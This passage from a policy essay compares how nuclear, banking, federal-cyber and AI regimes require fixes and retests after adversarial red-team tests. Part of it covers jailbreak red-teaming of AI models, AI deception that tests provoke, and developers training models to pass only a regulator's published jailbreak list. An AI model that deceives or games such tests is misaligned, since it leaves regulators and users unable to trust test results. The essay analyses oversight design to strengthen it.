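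NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners' instructions, gives operators a larger part in writing the scenarios. It keeps one NRC-led exercise per inspection instead of the two that staff recommended. After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the NRC will only observe an exercise that the operator conducts. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says that security inspections will take about half the resources under the wider changes and that the agency will still approve scenarios.

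The number of exercises matters because one attack tests only one plan. If one exercise has a 30% chance of revealing a weakness, two have a 51% chance.

NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the staff paper behind the decision, also proposed that an ineffective exercise no longer be a finding in itself. Operators would still have to record and correct the weaknesses, and inspectors would review a sample of the corrections. Staff argued that the words "effective" and "ineffective" had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios. The commissioners approved changing how the NRC describes outcomes to emphasize learning and correcting weaknesses.

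The staff have a point, because simulation can distort a result and people hide less when they don't expect blame. But the NRC was already rating these failures Green, which brings no further regulatory action once the operator has corrected the problem. Staff estimated that the change would save about two hours of paperwork per case, or about four hours a year at the recent rate of at most two ineffective exercises a year. But the annual report to Congress would no longer include the number of exercises the defenders lost. The retest rule also applies only when an exercise is "ineffective", so if the NRC drops the word, it needs another trigger for a retest.

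The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, attacked the decision as a loss of independence in *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026). The NRC's own staff had identified three safeguards against conflicts of interest: an independent attacking force, standard laser equipment, and scenarios the agency writes itself. None of these applies when the NRC observes an operator's own exercise. The law still requires the agency to deal with such conflicts, so the transition plan due to the commissioners by June 2028 will have to replace these safeguards. Staff also acknowledged that exercises still reveal weaknesses that are hard to see in a plant's documents.

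### Banks and their supervisors

Bank supervisors use a similar method, called threat-led testing, for computer attacks. The Bank of England launched its version, CBEST, in 2014. One specialist company studies who might attack a bank and how, and another imitates those attackers against the bank's live systems. Only a few of the bank's employees know about the test. The bank hires the testers, but supervisors follow the work from the planning stage. Afterwards the bank writes a remediation plan and discusses it with its supervisor, who tracks the plan's progress.

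A bank supervisor's main advantage is that they keep meeting the bank's managers and can ask about an overdue repair each time, whereas the FAA's Red Team left after a test. If the answers are poor, the supervisor can also use their general powers.

In its reviews of CBEST results, the Bank of England has repeatedly reported basic weaknesses, including poor control of passwords and access, badly configured or unpatched systems, slow detection of intruders, and staff who are tricked into letting an attacker in. The repetition suggests that banks don't learn much from one another's results. It doesn't prove that they ignore their own remediation plans, because different banks take the tests in different years. Outsiders could judge the plans only if the Bank published how many weaknesses reappeared in each bank's next test.

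The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in January 2025, requires financial firms that the authorities select to undergo such tests, normally at least every three years. The largest banks must use outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authorities approve, but must bring in outsiders for every third test. Testers and defenders review the attacks together afterwards.

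The firm then has to give the authorities a remediation plan that lists the cause of each weakness, the proposed repair, who is responsible for making it and the risk of doing nothing. This covers several of the steps at which TSA's findings got lost. But the certificate the firm receives confirms only that it carried out the test properly. The Act doesn't require the testers to attack each repair, so a supervisor who wants proof that the repairs work before the next test has to ask for it.

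### Patching by order

CISA can issue binding directives to US civilian agencies. In 2019 it gave them 15 days to fix critical flaws in systems exposed to the internet, and 30 days to fix high-severity ones. A 2021 directive set deadlines for fixing the flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. By default, agencies got two weeks for recent flaws and six months for older ones, and had to take a system off the network if they couldn't fix it in time.

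Compliance is simplest to check under this regime because an automated scan can usually show whether a patch is in place. The retest takes very little effort, and the agency can't easily dispute the result. CISA can't fine other agencies, but it reports to the White House budget office on their compliance.

The evidence suggests the deadlines help. Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security from outside, found in 2024 that federal agencies met the catalogue's deadlines more often than other organisations. The deadlines probably don't explain the whole difference, because CISA also gives agencies scanning tools and advice. The deadlines also don't always work, as CISA's red team found at the agency that took over two weeks to apply an existing patch.

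A patching deadline also covers only part of what red teams find. The catalogue lists known flaws in named products, not problems such as an administrator's password in a shared folder or staff who don't notice an intruder. An agency can therefore meet every deadline and still be breached by a red team.

### What AI law requires after a test

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a fix. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", must test them adversarially and assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

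The Act doesn't set a deadline for repairing a particular jailbreak. Developers can show that they comply by following a more detailed, voluntary code of practice, which requires those who sign it to define in advance which risks they will accept. If a model exceeds them, the developer must reduce the risk and assess it again before going ahead. That amounts to a retest, though the developer sets the pass mark and judges the result. The code also generally calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

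California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publicity. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and decide whether their safeguards are adequate. This gives a cautious company a reason to keep its commitments vague. A developer whose framework promises to fix and retest every universal jailbreak before release breaks the law if it doesn't do so, while one that promises only to "consider" test results can consider them and launch anyway.

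California can seek up to $1 million for each violation. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the EU's maximum would be $600 million. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but it doesn't count deception that a test was designed to provoke, so most red-team findings will never reach the state as incidents.

Illinois's SB 315 adds audits starting in 2028. These could help a lot if auditors follow a sample of findings from the tester's report to the retest. If they only confirm that the company has a procedure, the audits will show as little about repairs as GAO's closed recommendations did at TSA.

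On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force. Earlier that month Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

Embedded evaluators could solve selective disclosure, because they may see findings that the company would never publish. The NRC has long kept resident inspectors at nuclear plants for a similar reason. But those inspectors work for an agency that can issue orders, while an embedded evaluator has only the powers that his agreement with the company gives him. At a minimum, that agreement should let him report an unfixed finding to a named government office without the company's permission.

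| Regime | Who tests | Who sees the results | Is a fix required? | By when | Who retests | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants, January 2026 rules | NRC, using an industry-managed attack team | Operator and NRC; Congress gets a report | Yes | Temporary protection promptly, then a long-term plan | NRC, after an ineffective exercise | Green rating for a lost exercise; up to a shutdown order for worse problems |
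| UK banks, CBEST | Specialists the bank hires | Bank and supervisors | Supervisors expect it | Dates in the bank's plan | Not fixed in advance | Supervisors' general powers |
| EU financial firms | Outside testers, sometimes staff | Firm and authorities | Yes, through a remediation plan | Dates in the firm's plan | No separate retest; next test in about three years | Fines and orders |
| US civilian agencies | Automated scans | Agency and CISA | Yes, for listed flaws | Two weeks by default for recent flaws | Automated scans | No fine; report to the White House |
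| EU AI Act | Developer, and outsiders under the code | Developer and the EU's AI Office | Yes, for systemic risks | No fixed date; before going ahead under the code | Developer | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 | Developer | Developer; the public gets a summary | If its own framework says so | No fixed date | Nobody specified | Up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord | Company and outside auditor | Company and auditor | No legal duty | None | Nobody specified | None |

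### What compulsion costs

A test that can lead to an order has to be fair, and testers tend to leave out whatever is hard to test fairly. NRC staff plan to stop staging certain tactics that are difficult to simulate, such as attackers entering through narrow unattended openings, and to rely on other inspections to look for those weaknesses. They are also evaluating an industry-developed scoring system that would cap how many of the standard attacker's abilities one scenario can use. A cap can prevent absurd scenarios, but a real attacker wouldn't be bound by it. AI models could end up with similar gaps if developers trained them against a regulator's published list of jailbreaks and neglected the rest.

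A regulator can limit this by keeping penalties for the standard test and adding a second, freer test, as the FAA could have done. It would then penalize an operator for ignoring a finding from the freer test or missing the agreed date for a fix, but not for failing that test.

That makes testers less threatening, but still unwelcome. The nuclear operator that spent $37 million on repairs had a strong reason to prefer an easier test, whatever colour the NRC gave the finding. If a company expects one test in ten to lead to a repair bill that size, each test costs it $3.7 million on average. Lobbying for weaker tests can cost much less, especially when a whole industry shares the expense.

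Capture is therefore a risk even when nobody is corrupt. The regulator needs the industry's knowledge, staff and equipment, and it most often consults the people who will pay for the repairs. AI regulators are more exposed to this risk than the NRC, because developers control access to the models and employ many of the people who understand them. They can at least avoid the NRC's mistake of 2003 by having one group decide what attackers can plausibly do, and publish or file its conclusion, before another group asks developers what it would cost to stop those attacks.
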